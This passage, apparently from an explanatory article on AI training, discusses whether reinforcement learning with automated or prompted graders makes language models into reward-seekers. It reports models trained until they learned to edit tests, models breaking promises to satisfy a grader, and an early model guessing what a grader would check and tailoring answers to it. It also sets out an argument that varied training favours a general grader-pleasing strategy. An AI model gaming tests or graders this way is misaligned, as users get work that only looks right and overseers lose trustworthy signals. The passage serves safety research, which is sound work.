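The late version already broke its promises at a rate close to 87 per cent before it had trained on any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do this. Its behaviour changed when it trained on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished.

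Training that rewards cheating also widened the gap in two models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the invented documents may not have changed its behaviour enough to reveal it. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts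 to find documents that worked, and warn that a negative result is hard to interpret.

The grader in their documents was an automated program for checking code, so the experiment doesn't directly test prompted judges. But a model has a similar incentive whenever a grader's verdict can differ from what the user wants. A prompted judge may even be easier to anticipate, because its criteria are in ordinary language and another language model could often guess them from the question. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it.

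### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Suppose a model receives 1,000 rewards for one kind of task. A habit that works only on that task could benefit from all of them. If the rewards are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit gets only 10, but a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards could still benefit from all 1,000. The general strategy might therefore become more common than the specialised habits, even if it started out much rarer.

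Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, even a very rare tendency towards reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training is varied enough.

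Prompted judges make varied training much easier, although neither result is specific to them. Developers can use them to reward medical advice or creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Each of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions had its own rubric, so a model that could guess the rubric from the question would do well on all of them. If the rubric is good, guessing it is much the same as understanding what the user needs. But with the weights in the bicarbonate example, a model that got the dose wrong could still earn about half of the reward by showing its calculation and using the patient's values.
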